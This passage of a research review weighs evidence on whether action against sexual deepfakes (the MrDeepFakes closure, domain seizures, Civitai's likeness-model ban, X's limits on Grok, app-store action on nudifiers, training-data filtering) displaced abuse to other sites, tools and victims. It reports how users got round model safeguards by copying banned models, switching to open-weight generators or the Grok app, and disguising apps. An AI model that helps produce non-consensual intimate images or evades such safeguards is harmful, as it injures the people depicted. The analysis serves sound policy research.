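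An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and the site came back three days before the House vote. The weeks just before the event were therefore the least normal in the series. Some of the early surge on the request board may have been people making requests they couldn't make during the outage. This backlog would clear within weeks, so it is a poor explanation for a gap that averaged more than 3,000 posts a week until September. But the outage may also have changed who used the site or which boards they returned to.

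Growth on 4chan continued after the study ended. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) reports that daily activity on the request board nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, before the board closed in May 2026. People leaving MrDeepFakes would probably have arrived within a few months of its closure, so an increase that continued for a year looks more like a general trend.

Even if the event did cause the gaps, the study can't show how much was due to the law and how much to the closure, because the two came a week apart and the counts are weekly. The best policy response depends on the cause. If the closure sent users elsewhere, the authorities might do better to act against several sites at once. If the law's passage caused the gaps, perhaps because people learned from the news coverage where to find such material, closing more sites wouldn't help.

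### How much could have come from MrDeepFakes

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not follow individual users from the closed site, so the most direct evidence of displacement is missing. The size of MrDeepFakes still gives a rough limit on how much growth elsewhere its contributors could explain. The site had 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors in an earlier count. Even if they had made all of those posts within five years, the average would be under 190 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. If every contributor had moved to Website A and kept posting at the old rate, they would account for about a quarter of that increase.

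A weekly gap of 111.2 newly active contributors over 23 weeks adds up to about 2,560 extra on Website A, which is more contributors than MrDeepFakes had in the earlier count. Some of these are people counted twice, since anyone who stops for two months and returns counts as "newly active" again.

The limit is uncertain because MrDeepFakes may have been busier in its last year than on average, and because a post can contain one picture or hundreds. More importantly, contributors were a tiny part of the site's audience. After it closed, people who had only watched its videos may have started asking for fakes on 4chan or making their own. If so, the closure could have caused more posts elsewhere than the site had ever carried.

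The request board provides some evidence against this. Most of the requests on 4chan seemed to concern private individuals, whom the requesters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. Pictures of them are a poor substitute for the celebrity videos that MrDeepFakes mainly dealt in.

Displacement predicts that users will prefer the sites least likely to remove their posts, and the gaps do fit that prediction. Website A seems to have no removal process at all, and its gap equaled 47 percent of an average week's posts in its deepfake section. On 4chan, where posts vanish within days and removal requests usually arrive too late, the gap was 32 percent of an average week. Website B generally complies with removal requests and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it won't host. Its gap for "AI-generated" posts was 11 percent. With only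 three sites, this order could easily be a coincidence.

If deepfakes were growing quickly for other reasons, the law and the closure may have reduced them unnoticed. If better tools alone would have added 1,000 posts a week to Website A, a gap of 737 would mean that the law and closure had prevented 263. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's counts rule out a reduction large enough to outweigh the growth, but not a smaller one. Uncertainty about the trend therefore weakens both the claim that abuse moved and the claim that the law had no deterrent effect.

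The team that studied MrDeepFakes before it closed recorded its contributors and their posts. Researchers could test for movement more directly by checking how many of the 1,880 usernames, or how many of the videos, later appeared on other sites and when. Uploaders can change their names, so this would give a minimum estimate of movement.

### Bans and closures elsewhere online

Studies of other closures have found different results, partly because researchers measured the effects in different places. In a 2017 study, Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined hate speech on Reddit after it banned several forums in 2015. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite that study as evidence that bans can reduce activity and toxicity on the platform that imposes them. A platform that wants to protect its own users can count this as a success, but data from Reddit leave out what those forums' users wrote elsewhere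 after they left.

Studies that look beyond the original platform tend to be less encouraging. In 2021, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied what happened when two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, moved to new platforms. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite this study, among others, to support their view that banned communities often relocate, split up or drift towards places with weaker moderation. They see similar resilience in research on an extremist forum, illegal dark-web markets and attack-for-hire services, which knock websites offline for a fee.

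These findings are compatible because they measure different parts of the net effect. A move can matter even if the number of posts stays the same. Fewer people come across the material by accident on a small site, but those who go there may encounter fewer objections to it.

The closest parallel to the closure of MrDeepFakes is the closure of sex advertising sites. In 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA and SESTA, two laws against online sex trafficking, and two large advertising sites stopped operating within two weeks. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's summary, Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022) found that the laws and closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased significantly on offshore sites beyond the reach of American law.

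In both cases, a new law and the loss of a leading site came at almost the same time, and activity elsewhere grew. But people who advertise sex depend on it for income, so they have a strong reason to find another site quickly. They and their customers also need to find each other, so once some move to a new site, the others have good reason to follow. The sellers on MrDeepFakes were in a similar position, but most of its viewers were not. They could use whichever site came up in a search or lose interest.

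Payment doesn't seem to be essential either. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that much of the activity on 4chan continued without any obvious financial reward, as strangers made fakes for each other on request. Blocking payments would not stop them, but they need somewhere to meet, so losing a familiar board could still slow them down and leave some requests unanswered.

### The seizures of 2026

In June 2026, American authorities seized CFake.com and a related domain, SoCFake.com. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, this was the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted the Americans to the site, and French police arrested someone in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

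Seizing a domain removes a site's address but not necessarily its files, and the owner can register another. An arrest makes that less likely, at least for the person arrested. MrDeepFakes lost its data as well as a provider, which may be why its operators promised not to return.

In September the Manhattan district attorney seized another 12 domains, which sold or published sexual fakes of about 1,200 people, most of them public figures. The office called it the largest known seizure of its kind and promised to watch for the sites under other domains (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The case began with one woman's complaint (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026). The district attorney, Alvin Bragg, conceded that "there are a lot of sites". Prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced the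 seizure, so anyone who ran the 12 sites was free to start again.

Visitors who lost a site had many others to choose from. Earlier in the year, between 5 February and 19 March, the researchers Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale had found 88 sites hosting AI-made intimate images without consent. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that 38 of these were devoted to such images, and that 34 of the 38 appeared within the first two pages of Google results. The researchers searched for the sites by name and address, so someone who knew neither might have had more trouble finding them. They made no matching count before MrDeepFakes closed, so their figures don't show how many of the 38 sites opened or grew because of the closure.

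Many of these sites depend on the same few companies. Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online and load quickly, accounted for 33 of the 43 hosting services that the researchers identified on the 38 sites. Namecheap had registered 13 of the 38 domains. If one such company dropped all its deepfake customers at once, many sites would need a new supplier, and visitors would have fewer places to go in the meantime. Losing one supplier can close even the largest site, as happened to MrDeepFakes. Smaller operators may find it easier to switch. Many of the sites also use WordPress software, which is free to install, and a WordPress spokesperson told Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, that WordPress.org has no control over independently hosted sites.

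There is little evidence so far about where people went after the seizures. Shultz's audit of politicians is the most useful starting point. In July 2026 he searched for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union on 160 domains known for deepfake pornography and similar material. He found 147 of them in such material or in pages linked to it. The results included 47 search records from one seized domain that were still visible on Google more than a month after the seizure. Counting those records as live pages would underestimate the seizure's effect.

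The September seizures removed eight of the domains in Shultz's audit, and with them the exposure of 19 members of parliament. Repeating the search a few months later would show whether fakes of those 19 had reappeared on other domains. Members whose exposure was on domains that stayed open could serve as the control. The search would have to include new domains, because a list fixed in July would miss any site that opened to replace the ones that closed.

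Shultz thinks that deepfake production has "moved into the shadows" since MrDeepFakes and CFake disappeared. His audit covered only five days, so it can't show whether production moved, but other reporting makes the idea plausible. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes users who are learning to make sexual images in private as the legal risks of sharing them increase. Victims benefit if these users keep the images to themselves, but users can still harm them out of public view by sending the images to their friends or using them for blackmail.

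Closing a site that shares fakes also leaves the tools for making them available. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* describes the closure of MrDeepFakes as progress against distribution but finds that such images are as easy to make as ever. The main address of one nudifier, Clothoff, still received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, five months after MrDeepFakes closed.

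## Movement between tools after one is restricted

Companies have also restricted some of the tools that people use to make fakes. Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models, deleted models of real people. X limited what Grok would do to photographs, and app stores acted against nudifiers. In all three cases, the risk is that people switch to another tool, which is called tactical displacement. The restrictions should be judged by whether the total number of fakes fell, but the evidence on that is mostly indirect.

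### Civitai's ban on likeness models

By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted nearly all the likeness models that researchers could find. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models there that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", almost 2,400 of them new that December. Users had downloaded the tagged models 14.9 million times since November 2022. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reached a similar total by a different method, estimating that about 15 percent of the site's 221,304 add-ons, or roughly 33,000, reproduced a particular person.

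Card payment processors then put pressure on Civitai. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site first stopped people from earning money with content showing real people and made that content harder to find. In May 2025 it banned models of real people, citing the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would hamper the production of sexual fakes "at least temporarily".

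Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but it had given uploaders some warning, and users were already organising to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models and found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a much larger site that hosts AI models of every kind. In December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues had found only about 200 deepfake models there, although they left out models that few people used. Users organised the copying in response to Civitai's new rules, so there is little doubt that the rules caused it.

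This shows that files moved, but not how much misuse moved with them. The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of the deleted models, and more may have survived elsewhere. Even a tenth of the models could meet much more than a tenth of the demand. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, the 100 most popular celebrity models made up 0.3 percent of the total but almost 10 percent of the downloads. If people saved the popular models first, many users may still have found the one they wanted. Anyone who downloaded a model before the ban also kept it.

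The copies were much harder to find, however. They had generic names, so a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face would not bring them up. Most users had probably never made a likeness model. All of Civitai's celebrity models came from only 2,804 accounts, almost half of which had uploaded just one. A user who couldn't find the model he wanted would have to learn to train one, try a nudifier or give up.

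Downloads would indicate use better than the number of copies does. Civitai's celebrity models averaged about 570,000 downloads a month over the 26 months that Hawkins and colleagues studied. Each of the 5,000 copies would need about 115 downloads a month to match that. Hugging Face reports monthly downloads, and the 200 or so deepfake models there in December 2024 had about 78,000 in total. Repeating that count after the ban would show whether people were using the copies or only storing them.

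#### Copies made before the ban

Users had also rushed to save models a few weeks earlier. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied, across eight sites, 23,947 models that their makers advertised for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. On 23 April 2025 Civitai tightened its content rules. The next day an archive site gained a large batch of Civitai's models, which made up 79 percent of the harmful models it added that month.

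By May 2026, 997 of the 8,318 harmful models in the archive had disappeared from Civitai but were still available as copies. That is 12 percent of the archived models. To calculate the share of banned models that survived, Wang and colleagues would have needed to know how many models Civitai had removed in total. Most of the other archived models apparently remained on their original sites, so the archive had given users a second source without moving them from the first.

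Only 935 of the 23,947 models depicted real people, while three-quarters were for making sexual or nude images of any kind. The study is therefore better evidence about how sexual models spread than about deepfakes. New harmful models on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, which suggests that the April rules did not drive many makers away.

#### What happened on 4chan

Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, looked for signs of movement on a 4chan board where people make sexual fakes and exchange tools for making them. Mentions of models and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, and the researchers suggest that people displaced from Civitai may have caused the increase. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they cannot compare the rise with mentions from before the ban. A popular new model or a busier summer on the board could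 also have caused the rise.

Their data also show people struggling to replace what they had lost. One person complained in July that he couldn't find models of two celebrities. Guides that circulated on the board led to 156 likeness models of 141 women, a tiny selection compared with Civitai's. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for someone else to make a picture got one in reply. Their automatic labelling probably missed some replies, but it would have to have missed a great many for such requests to have succeeded often.

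Deleted models stayed in circulation. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, found that 63 percent of the models 4chan users shared through one archive had been removed from their original site at least once. The ban probably had little effect on people already in these communities. It is more likely to have stopped people who would have searched Civitai for a name and downloaded the first result, but nobody can say how many there were without figures on use.

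### Grok after January 2026

Users of X can call on Grok by mentioning it in a public reply, and in December 2025 xAI let it edit pictures this way. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that someone who wanted a sexual fake previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the picture in private and then post it somewhere, whereas a single public reply on X did all of this.

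The number of sexualised images made with Grok grew very quickly. In January, Bloomberg reported thousands of undressed images an hour, and one count put the hourly figure at about 6,700 sexualised images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, later updated) cites a peak of 7,751 in one hour on 8 January. On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced a technical block on editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The separate Grok app stayed open, so users who met these limits on X had an obvious substitute.

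Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still made intimate images of real people on X. They sampled 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and they could retrieve the images from 50,041. An AI model picked out 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for intimate imagery of a real person and received it. An annotator checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. The share falls to 2.94 percent without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

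#### Why the two figures can't be subtracted

The January figures are numbers of images, whereas 3 percent is a share of conversations, which can stay the same even if the number of abusive conversations falls sharply. Suppose Grok had 100,000 image conversations a day before the limits, and 3,000 of them were abusive. If charging for the feature cut every kind of use by 90 percent, 10,000 conversations would remain, and 300 of them, still 3 percent, would be abusive.

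The two measures may also cover different images. A count of "sexualised" images can include some that Fontana and colleagues would have rejected because the user hadn't asked for intimate imagery or the person wasn't real. One conversation can also contain several images. The January counts came at the height of a craze that might have faded even without the limits. Fontana and colleagues have no sample from before the limits, and say they can't tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

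A rough calculation still suggests that public abuse fell from its peak. The sample contained about 41 confirmed cases a day. If Grok had kept producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, it would have produced about 160,000 a day. To match that rate, the sample would have to cover only one in every 3,900 public Grok conversations, which implies about 215 million conversations a day and seems far too many. The two counts use different definitions, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. The calculation doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the limits.

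#### Where blocked users could go

Even a large fall on X would not show that total misuse fell, because Fontana and colleagues couldn't observe private use of Grok. Switching to the app required hardly any new knowledge, though users who switched lost the audience they had on X. Some of this displacement may therefore have been benign, provided users kept the pictures to themselves. People who had used nudifiers before December could also go back to them.

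The cases that remained on X came disproportionately from committed users. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, but the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56 percent of cases, and nine accounted for 20 percent. Repeat users are also the most likely to find another tool if X blocks them. Suspending the top nine would have removed their cases from the sample, at least until they opened new accounts.

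In the remaining cases, Fontana and colleagues classed about 25 percent of the people depicted as content creators, 24 percent as celebrities and 23 percent as private individuals. These shares are uncertain because the AI model that assigned the categories was right only 52 percent of the time when the researchers checked it. The shares also can't be used to tell whether the limits changed whom users targeted, because there is no similar breakdown from before January.

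### Nudifier apps and sites

Nudifiers are easier to replace than Grok or Civitai because many sellers offer nearly the same service. By one count, traffic to nudifier sites was up 4 percent in October 2025. App stores later acted against the apps, and by June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that searching the stores no longer brought them up. But in October the Tech Transparency Project, which investigates technology companies, found 135 nudifier apps. In November AI Forensics, which audits online platforms, and the magazine *WIRED* identified more than 400 disguised apps and domains.

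These findings are compatible because a search for an obvious term won't find an app that pretends to do something else. The November figure includes web domains as well as apps and came from a different investigation, so the findings don't show that the number of nudifiers tripled in a month. Medeiros and colleagues report that earlier investigations had already identified more than 100 nudifier apps in Apple's and Google's stores, so the 135 found in October can't establish a rise or a fall either.

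#### What disguise costs a seller

Sellers' use of disguise is good evidence that they adapted to enforcement instead of leaving the business. A company doesn't normally hide its main selling point, so one that does probably expects to lose its listing otherwise.

A disguised app loses the customers who would have found it by searching. Its seller has to reach them through advertisements, social media or word of mouth, and a promotion clear enough to attract customers may also alert moderators. If the store removes the app, the seller loses its reviews and has to start again. These obstacles matter most to small sellers and to those whose customers are curious but not determined. But an app that looks like an ordinary photo editor may introduce the feature to people who weren't looking for it, including children.

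Sellers also reach customers through Reddit. Medeiros and colleagues examined six Reddit forums about AI-made sexual content and found mentions of 54 commercial nudifiers. Of the 1,543 people who mentioned one, two-thirds also posted a referral link, which typically earned them free credits if someone else signed up. More than a quarter of these 1,543 people promoted several nudifiers, and some promoted as many as 11. Someone who lost access to one nudifier could therefore come across its competitors in the same forums.

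In an October 2025 discussion, a user who could no longer reach a nudifier asked what had happened to it. Another complained of losing unused credits, and a third posted a link to a rival service. Customers could switch at once, but they had to pay again and had a reason to distrust the next seller.

How much users promote a nudifier also depends on the rewards they get for it. The most-mentioned nudifier on these forums changed its terms that October so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits from users' accounts. Mentions of it fell sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints. The company chose to make this change, which was not a safeguard, and the researchers counted mentions rather than pictures. Still, the drop suggests that payment firms or app stores could disrupt the trade by making referrals worthless, although some users moved to other nudifiers.

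#### What traffic can't show

The 4 percent rise in traffic doesn't show whether total use grew. If app store restrictions push customers to websites, traffic to the sites can rise while the total number of users falls. A visitor may also leave without making anything, and a paying customer can make dozens of pictures in one visit. To measure displacement, researchers would need to count customers or pictures across both apps and sites, from before the stores acted until well afterwards.

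### Open-weight models as substitutes

Users blocked by Civitai, Grok or an app store can also turn to an open-weight model on their own computer. How easily they can do this depends on decisions the model's developer made before releasing it. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who train a realistic model on sexual material and release it without lasting safeguards contribute to foreseeable harm.

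Kamachee and colleagues begin with two image generators from 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and ran it on its own servers. OpenAI had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and it checked both requests and finished pictures. The researchers know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 to make sexual fakes of individuals on a large scale. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1 as an open-weight model, with sexual images in its training data and a filter that users could switch off. Within months, communities had formed around making sexual fakes with it and its descendants. OpenAI's safeguards may have kept DALL-E 2 from causing much of this harm, but they could not stop people from using a comparable model that lacked them.

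#### When the developer filtered the training data

Stability AI came close to running an experiment when it filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 and then apparently allowed them again for its successor, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for modified versions of each model and counted how many carried a sexual-content tag.

| Model | Released | Sexual images in training data | Modified versions tagged as sexual | Tagged versions per 100 others |
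|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August–October 2022 | Included | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | Filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

The drop from 37,075 to 186 exaggerates the filter's effect on people who adopted the new model, because hardly anybody built on that model for any purpose. The ratios in the last column imply that Stable Diffusion 2 had only about 930 other modified versions, compared with about 76,000 for Stable Diffusion 1. If Stable Diffusion 2's users had made sexual versions at the earlier model's rate, there would have been about 460 instead of 186, so the reduction was about 60 percent, which is still substantial.

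The filter was probably one reason the model was unpopular. Users on Reddit complained that the model was poor at sexual content and at depicting celebrities, and one said that people had abandoned it for that reason. The filter kept people who wanted sexual images from getting a better tool, but they could still use Stable Diffusion 1, which was already on their computers. The filter might have been much more effective if Stability AI had applied it to the first version.

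All these counts cover sexual content in general, most of which may show invented people. Kamachee and colleagues treat this content as a proxy for abuse, assuming that a model people like for making sexual content will also work for abuse. The models also differed in design and quality, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

#### Whether later safeguards still matter

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards are pointless now because unguarded models are already in circulation and anyone can use them. They argue that small obstacles still deter many people, especially teenagers with little technical skill, who commit much of this abuse. Their main evidence comes from online piracy. One study they cite found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though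 the pirated copies remained available to anyone who looked hard enough.

The comparison with film piracy is imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, but a man who wants a sexual picture of a colleague has no lawful alternative and may search for longer. Still, the piracy figures show that people give up on things they could have found with more effort, and casual users who lost Civitai's search box would probably do the same.

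Old models also become less attractive as better ones appear. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped after Black Forest Labs released Flux, a more capable open-weight image model, in August 2024. By December, 44 percent of the new Flux add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues examined there depicted real people. This growth came from a better tool and did not require anyone to have been blocked elsewhere. Safeguards on the next model can therefore matter even when the last one had none, because users who have to stay with an older model get less convincing fakes.

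Video generators are now at a similar stage. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular families of open-weight video models and found that a few supplied most of the sexual content. One family accounted for 62 percent of the search results for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models. Its developer said it had filtered the training data, so filtering is not always enough. Only one other developer reported filtering, in an email to the researchers, and none of the ten reported testing whether users could restore a model's ability to generate sexual content by training it further.

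Developers can test for this before release. They can also offer a model on their own servers first, see how people try to misuse it, and fix the problems they find before they publish the weights.

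## Movement from famous victims to private ones

If protecting famous people pushed abuse onto others, private people should make up a growing share of those depicted in sexual fakes. One study found that most of the people depicted on MrDeepFakes in late 2023 were entertainers, and another found that most of the fakes on a 4chan board in early 2026 showed people who weren't famous. Target displacement could explain this contrast, but so could differences between the two sites and between the tools their users had.

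### Who appeared on each site

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Chi Cui, Yixin Wu and Yang Zhang studied 4chan's Adult Requests board from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They collected 3,661 threads and used software to pick out the sexual images that AI had made or altered. They included every video they could process, because more than 98 percent of a sample of 200 videos were AI-made sexual content. This gave 24,105 fakes, of which 55.8 percent showed people who weren't celebrities. Of the 16,876 requests on the board, 74.75 percent were for fakes of non-celebrities.

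The researchers counted actors, singers, politicians, athletes and any influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as celebrities. Google's Gemini model sorted the faces in two steps, first trying to name the person and then checking the answer against the whole picture. It correctly classified 88 of 100 images that the researchers had labelled by hand. The true share of non-celebrities would be about 44 percent if all the errors were celebrities whom Gemini failed to recognise, and about 68 percent if they were all non-celebrities whom it mistook for celebrities. The first kind of error seems more likely, because the researchers instructed Gemini to answer "Unknown" in uncertain cases.

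Cui and colleagues say that earlier research put the non-celebrity share at only 4.7 percent, but they appear to have misread the figure. It seems to come from Han and colleagues' *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, which found that 95.3 percent of the most frequently depicted people were women. The other 4.7 percent were therefore not women, whether or not they were famous. The study's introduction may have caused the confusion by describing the 95.3 percent as "women actors and musicians". But its detailed results list 58 percent as actors and 30 percent as musicians, which is at most 88 percent in total.

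MrDeepFakes required a celebrity to have more than 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on another large platform. Han and colleagues measured the fame of the 1,942 people depicted most often and found that 271 (14 percent) had far fewer followers than that, including 29 with no online presence. Some of the 271 still had public roles. For example, two uploaders had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom had few followers online.

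| | MrDeepFakes | 4chan's Adult Requests board |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Videos online in October and November 2023 | 27 January to 8 March 2026 |
| Rule about targets | Celebrities only, loosely enforced | No rule about fame |
| What the researchers classified | The 1,942 people depicted most often | 24,105 images and videos |
| Followers an influencer needed to count as a celebrity | 100,000 or 200,000, depending on the platform | 10,000 |
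| Non-celebrity share | 14% of people | 55.8% of images and videos |

The corrected figures still differ greatly, and counting people on both sites would probably widen the gap. The 4chan fakes showed 2,700 celebrities, each in about four fakes on average. If each non-celebrity appeared in two, there would be about 6,700 of them, or 71 percent of everyone depicted.

But MrDeepFakes barred private targets, so a count of its videos can't show how many of its users would have targeted private people if allowed. The two studies are also more than two years apart and cover different communities.

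### Famous women were still available on 4chan

Little stopped people on 4chan from choosing a famous victim. Requests for celebrities succeeded slightly more often than requests for other people (25.2 percent versus 21.7 percent). Creators on the board relied heavily on open-weight models, which have no list of protected people. Stable Diffusion models produced 42.4 percent of the fully generated images, and Wan, a Chinese video model, produced 66.5 percent of the videos.

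If a hosted tool blocked someone from making a fake of an actress, he could therefore ask the board for a fake of her. If he asked for a fake of his co-worker instead, the celebrity safeguard would be a poor explanation for the switch.

Civitai's deletion of likeness models may have made it harder to fake some famous women convincingly, but users could still animate a single photograph of an actress.

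### One photograph instead of thousands

Most makers on MrDeepFakes used face-swapping software. The site's guides recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target's face, from many angles and with varied expressions. Film and television supply that many pictures of an actress, but hardly anyone has that many of a co-worker. A likeness model needs only about 20 good photographs, and a nudifier or a video model such as Wan needs one.

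The 4chan results fit this explanation. People can make the videos from a single photograph, and non-celebrities appeared in 60.3 percent of them, compared with 53.5 percent of the images. SDXL, an image model for which many celebrity likeness models exist, accounted for 36.4 percent of the fully generated images of celebrities but 18.2 percent of those of other people.

Better evidence comes from 2019, when people were using both face-swapping tools and tools that "stripped" women in photographs. That July someone launched a bot, an automated account, on the messaging app Telegram that did this for free from a single uploaded photograph. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020) reports a poll of the bot's users in which 70 percent said they were targeting private individuals and 16 percent celebrities. According to the Miami Herald, 63 percent were mainly interested in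 women they knew in real life. Yet the vast majority of pornographic deepfake videos online in 2019 showed celebrities. Those videos came from the face-swapping tools, which required some programming skill and a powerful graphics processor.

The poll's respondents were self-selected and may not have been typical users. But pictures posted in the bot's channels largely confirmed their answers, and most of these pictures seemed to come from social media pages or private messages.

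The Telegram poll is also a better baseline than MrDeepFakes for judging change, because neither the bot nor the 4chan board required its targets to be famous. In the poll, 70 percent of the bot's users targeted private people, as did about 75 percent of 4chan requests in 2026. The celebrity share was higher after companies introduced celebrity safeguards, at 25 percent on 4chan compared with 16 percent in the poll. The bot's users were mostly from Russia and other former Soviet countries, and a poll differs from a count of requests, so small differences mean little. But the comparison does not show the large shift that the MrDeepFakes figures suggest.

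### What people request and what makers publish

On one 4chan board, non-celebrities made up 75 percent of the requests for fakes but only 56 percent of the fakes themselves. The requests and fakes appeared in the same six weeks, so differences in date, rules or available tools can't explain the gap. Makers who want attention have a reason to publish fakes of famous women, whom more viewers will recognise. Requests show more directly whom other users want to see, so a researcher who saw only the fakes would have underestimated demand for private targets.

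Requests for new fakes may overstate the demand for fakes of private people relative to famous ones, because a man who wants a fake of a singer can often find an existing one, while a fake of his co-worker has to be made.

Even on MrDeepFakes, some buyers asked for fakes of private people. Han and colleagues read a random sample of 263 paid requests and found eight that said the target was not a celebrity. Two of these described someone the buyer knew. One buyer who had asked for a fake of his partner later thanked the maker for finishing it within a week from "just a few photos". The eight requests are only 3 percent of the sample, but that may understate demand, because the site's rules forbade such requests and buyers could negotiate in private messages that the researchers didn't see. A community leader on the site wrote that new tools meant makers were no longer limited to celebrities.

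A few makers can also influence whom others request. On 4chan, 61 named accounts posted a fifth of all the fakes, and requests peaked when the most productive of them opened new threads. One maker excluded celebrities and accepted only people the requester knew in real life. Another said he was more likely to choose a woman if the requester gave her name and explained their relationship. Other makers might have produced a different mix of victims, so six weeks on one board may not be typical.

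*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined a section of Civitai where users offered rewards for custom content. It found 321 requests for deepfakes, of which 289 were of women and only 24 were for explicit content. The researchers identified the targets' professions from public records such as Wikipedia and social media profiles, which works better for famous people than for private ones.

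### Private victims whom earlier studies missed

Fakes of private people are harder to find because they are spread across many victims. In the 4chan sample, the 50 celebrities depicted most often accounted for 38 percent of all celebrity fakes, and one celebrity appeared in 38 threads. Fakes of a private person rarely appeared outside the thread where they were first posted. Researchers who sample large public sites will therefore repeatedly find the same famous women.

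The MrDeepFakes study may also have undercounted private victims. More than 40 percent of the 3,803 people named on the site appeared in only one video, but Han and colleagues checked the fame of only the 1,942 depicted most often. They found that 14 percent of those weren't celebrities. If half of the remaining 1,861 weren't celebrities either, the overall share would be 32 percent. Private victims can also be mislabeled as celebrities. Hawkins and colleagues found that some of the likeness models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai showed people with few followers.

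Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. The share reporting private victims depended on whether the question was about seeing AI-made sexual content or making it. Among those who had seen sexual content they believed was AI-made, 64 percent had seen celebrities and 24 percent had seen themselves or someone they knew. Among those who had made such content or knew someone who had, 63 percent said it showed themselves or people they knew.

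Both answers can be accurate, because one fake of a singer may reach millions of teenagers while a fake of a classmate stays in a group chat. The 63 percent includes pictures that teenagers made of themselves, so it overstates the share in which the victim was someone else. Even so, researchers who asked only what teenagers had seen would conclude that AI sexual content mainly depicted celebrities.

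### When a site for celebrity fakes closes

Closing a site devoted to famous women could put private women at greater risk. MrDeepFakes enforced its celebrities-only rule loosely, but the rule probably still kept many private people off the site. A user who moved to 4chan after the site closed would have found people who made fakes for free, often needed only one photograph and in some threads refused to make fakes of celebrities. He might then have begun to request fakes of women he knew, moving the abuse to both a new site and a new kind of victim.

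Activity rose on 4chan, where most requests seemed to concern private people. This fits this account, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not compare requests before and after the closure. Posting also rose on Website A, which allows deepfakes only of adults who meet one of several tests of notoriety. At least some of the growth therefore occurred where the rules excluded private people.

The size of MrDeepFakes doesn't settle whether its users moved to 4chan either. By November 2023, they had made 1,241 public requests in more than five years, while 4chan's users made 12,615 requests for fakes of private people in 41 days. The people who had made requests on MrDeepFakes could account for only a small part of 4chan's total unless they had begun asking far more often. But MrDeepFakes also had about 611,000 registered accounts, and most of their owners had never made a public request. If just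 2 percent of them had each made one request for a fake of a private person on 4chan during those 41 days, they would account for nearly all of the 12,615.

Researchers could check whom requests targeted in existing archives of the 4chan board. If private people were already the targets of about three-quarters of requests in early 2025, the closure probably did not change whom users chose. If their share rose sharply in May and June, it would be more plausible that the closure pushed users toward private victims, though another new tool could have had the same effect.

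### How many private people are affected

UNICEF announced in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had said someone turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes within the past year. In some of these countries, that was 1 child in 25. The estimate comes from nationally representative household surveys of children aged 12 to 17.

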